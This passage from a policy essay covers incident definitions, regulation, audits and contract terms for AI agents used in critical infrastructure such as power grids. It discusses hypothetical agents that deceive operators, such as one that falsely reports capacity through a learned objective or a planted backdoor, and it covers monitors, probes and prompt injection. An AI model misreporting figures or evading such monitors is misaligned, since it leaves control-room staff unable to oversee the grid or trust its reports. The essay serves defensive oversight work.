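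The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical equipment. A near-miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

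A footnote treats actions that result from prompt injection, or from a model with an intentional backdoor, as instructed. Suppose the grid agent reports 1,200 megawatts because it followed an intruder's note. That is a cybersecurity incident, and under the footnote the agent's action is not the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent instead learned in training to report whatever keeps reserve purchases low, the false report probably counts as a control incident, because it undermines the control room's oversight. If the agent read the database an hour too early, it made an ordinary error. All three cases look the same to the shift engineer when the evening peak arrives.

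An expert at BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, raised this objection in a sponsored article on BleepingComputer. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the expert argued that the distinction is hard to apply because an agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident happens. Investigators do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions. The Mitiga co-founder who wrote in TechRadar also calls the exclusion a blind spot. He adds that the practices list four layers to monitor (model, surrounding software, host machine and network) but omit the logins and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Both companies sell security services.

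The objection is right about the first few hours but matters less later. The definition depends on whether anyone instructed the action, which staff can mostly determine from the agent's inputs. If the company has kept every document the agent read, staff can search for a planted instruction and rerun the task without it. A backdoor from training is much harder to rule out, because its trigger may look like ordinary text. The company eventually needs to tell an injection from an objective the model learned in training, because filtering maintenance notes will stop the injection but won't change the objective. It makes sense to contain the agent first and classify the incident afterwards.

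The dispatcher that favours its vendor doesn't fit the definition well. If the vendor deliberately trained it to maximise trading revenue, the instruction came from a company that is neither the operator nor an obvious adversary.

The practices National Law Review lists include monitoring agents' reasoning as well as their outputs, and treating that material as if it might contain attacks on the monitor. Before restarting an agent after an incident, the organisation should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. If the incident happened in training, the organisation should recover in a way that doesn't make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Training a model against a probe carries the same risk.

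The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the auditors would assess an organisation's protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. They would therefore examine how well a developer could notice and contain misbehaviour, rather than the model's goals.

NIST may later write guidance that fits operators better. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work on how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a new part of its standard incident-response guide to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A false capacity report that no intruder caused would belong there.

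### Rules for Europe, banks and grids

The European Union's AI Act is binding and treats AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Providers will have to manage risks, make logging and human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

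Providers must also describe in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for, but this gives only the stated objective. A battery vendor could in good faith describe a dispatcher as designed for reliability, yet have trained it to put revenue first in a shortage. The documentation is for the authorities, while the operator receives instructions for use. For infrastructure systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance.

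The Act might not cover the grid agent. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, such as those that monitor water pressure. An agent that writes an afternoon report for a shift engineer only advises a person, so its vendor could argue that it isn't a safety component.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to requiring evidence about a model's aims. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess the risk that people lose control of a model, and they should consider deception and misalignment with human intent as part of this. They send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but a grid company that wanted the same evidence would have to negotiate for it.

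Bank supervisors have long required somebody other than a model's builder to check it. Under American guidance from 2011, independent staff examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. If a vendor keeps the details secret, the bank should still obtain evidence of how the vendor developed and tested the model, and rely more heavily on its own comparisons. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, also call for independent validation.

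This approach suits a model that estimates which borrowers will default, because the bank eventually finds out who did. A lopsided training penalty like the capacity forecaster's would show up as a consistent error in one direction. An agent that writes advice produces fewer outcomes to compare, and a validator who finds that its advice was good on average still doesn't know its objective.

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU banks' contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit, which grid companies may lack. These rights may not help much when the bank's contract is with a vendor but the model's weights belong to a developer further up the supply chain.

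The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the mandatory grid standards in North America. They apply to the grid company whatever software it uses. Among other things, they require certified control-room staff, procedures for handling poor-quality real-time data, and plans for managing cyber risks from suppliers. NERC has also discussed AI in real-time operations in a non-binding white paper. The standards make the company answerable for its reserves even if an agent misled it, but they don't give it a way to examine the agent.

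In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) recommend that governments and companies now apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology to AI in critical infrastructure. They cite the precedent of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect that changing course will become difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is built in, and that fewer people will be able to step in as AI displaces staff.

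The paper's argument about timing applies well to contracts, because an operator has the most leverage before it depends on the product. However, the paper aims for resilience, and a resilient grid can survive a false capacity report, whatever its cause, without its operators knowing the report was false.

### The case for and against mandatory white-box audits

Only the developer of a hosted closed model can run the methods that examine its internals. A government could change this by requiring developers to admit outside auditors, and the main reason to do so is that operators can't check the model themselves. Most British financial firms already rely on vendor assurance for their most important third-party systems, but a vendor that rents its model from a developer may know little more about it than its customers do. The developer knows more but has a commercial interest in finding no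 problems.

One audit could also serve everyone who uses the model. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, few grid companies would pay for it alone, but 500 operators could split the cost for $4,000 each.

Developers have good reasons to resist demands for access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Every auditor with a copy is another target for thieves. Training records reveal methods that competitors would like to have, and logs may contain customers' data. Audits are also slow compared with how often developers release models. The AISI auditors spent 240 hours on five models, while Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 within about three months.

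Auditors can avoid most of the security problem by working inside the developer's systems. They bring their tools and questions and take away only results, so the weights never leave. But the developer then controls the machines, so the auditors need a way to confirm that the model they are examining is the one on sale, such as comparing a fingerprint of its weights with one from the production servers. They should also choose their own material, which the outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation couldn't do.

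The cost is a reason to limit any outside-audit duty to the few general models that many essential services share. A harder objection is that audits still miss many planted objectives, so a compulsory certificate might reassure operators more than it should. This seems a reason to make auditors report their miss rates, not to leave all the checking to the developer. Illinois's SB 315 contains outside-audit duties. The value of any such duty to an operator depends on whether the auditors examine the model itself or only the developer's paperwork.

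### Terms an operator could ask for now

A grid company can put these demands in a contract without waiting for legislation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a need for audit rights, incident-notification clauses and commitments on evidence, because vendors, resellers and cloud providers may control the technical records. But a small operator has little influence over a frontier developer, and a vendor can pass on only the rights it has obtained itself. Operators that use the same product could negotiate together.

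Behavioural tests are useful only if the company knows which model it tested. The contract should name the exact model and version and require notice, perhaps 30 days, before any change. The company also needs a test copy of the new version so that staff can rerun the scarcity hours on it before it goes live. Developers don't reliably volunteer model and version details. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents involving agents, and IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version.

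To monitor a model's written reasoning, the company should ask for the full chain of thought. The developer of a closed model will probably refuse. The next best contract term would require the developer to run a monitor on the full text and forward every alert, using the company's own list of violations, such as reporting a different figure from the one calculated. Because access to the reasoning can make a monitor perform worse, the developer should also state how many planted violations the monitor catches with and without that access, and how many honest reports the monitor flags.

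The developer could run a probe in the same way and attach its score to each report. The company would supply archived days with known capacity as test cases. In return, the developer should give the company the probe's false-positive rate per report on those days and its catch rate on kinds of deception that weren't included in its training. The company can't judge the probe's value without that catch rate.

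For audits, the company should ask to see the latest outside report, including what access the auditors had and how many hours they spent. It should also ask how many planted objectives the auditors found in a blind trial and how many unmodified copies they wrongly flagged. Few developers could supply all of this today, but asking takes little effort, and the answer helps a buyer choose between two products.

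A contract can come closest to the product's objective by requiring the vendor to disclose its training history. The vendor should list in writing the rewards and penalties it used to train the product, and every way it earns money from the product's decisions. The battery vendor would have to disclose its share of the trading income, so staff would know to test the dispatcher in shortages. If the list turned out to be false, the company would have a legal claim. The vendor can provide the list without revealing any weights, but if the product is built on someone else's model, the list would cover only the vendor's own training.

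Checks against meters and ledgers depend on records that the agent can't change. The contract should give the agent its own login, deny it write access to the plant archive and all logs, and require the vendor to hand over complete records of tool calls, including those the system rejected. It should also set how long each party keeps these records. In Manifold's sample, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, so keeping logs for the typical 90 days leaves little margin. A year would be safer, though National Law Review warns that companies must reconcile longer retention with their privacy obligations.

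For a small controller, the company can ask for a proof. The vendor should either supply the weights or pay an independent firm to run the solver. It should also state the range of inputs and the grid layouts that the proof covers. Retraining the controller should require a new proof.

An incident clause should be triggered by what the agent did, because it may take weeks to find out why. Triggers could include a materially false figure that reached the control room, an attempt to bypass an access barrier, or any change to a log. The vendor might have 72 hours to report the event and longer to explain it. The vendor should preserve the model version and every input from the start, since an AI system may not repeat its behaviour when investigators rerun the task.

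The company also needs the right to switch off the AI features and keep using the rest of the product, as CISA and its partners recommend. This right lets the company act on what the other checks find. Without it, operators with good evidence that their agent overstates reserve might have to keep the agent running through a January peak because the same software displays the outage notices.
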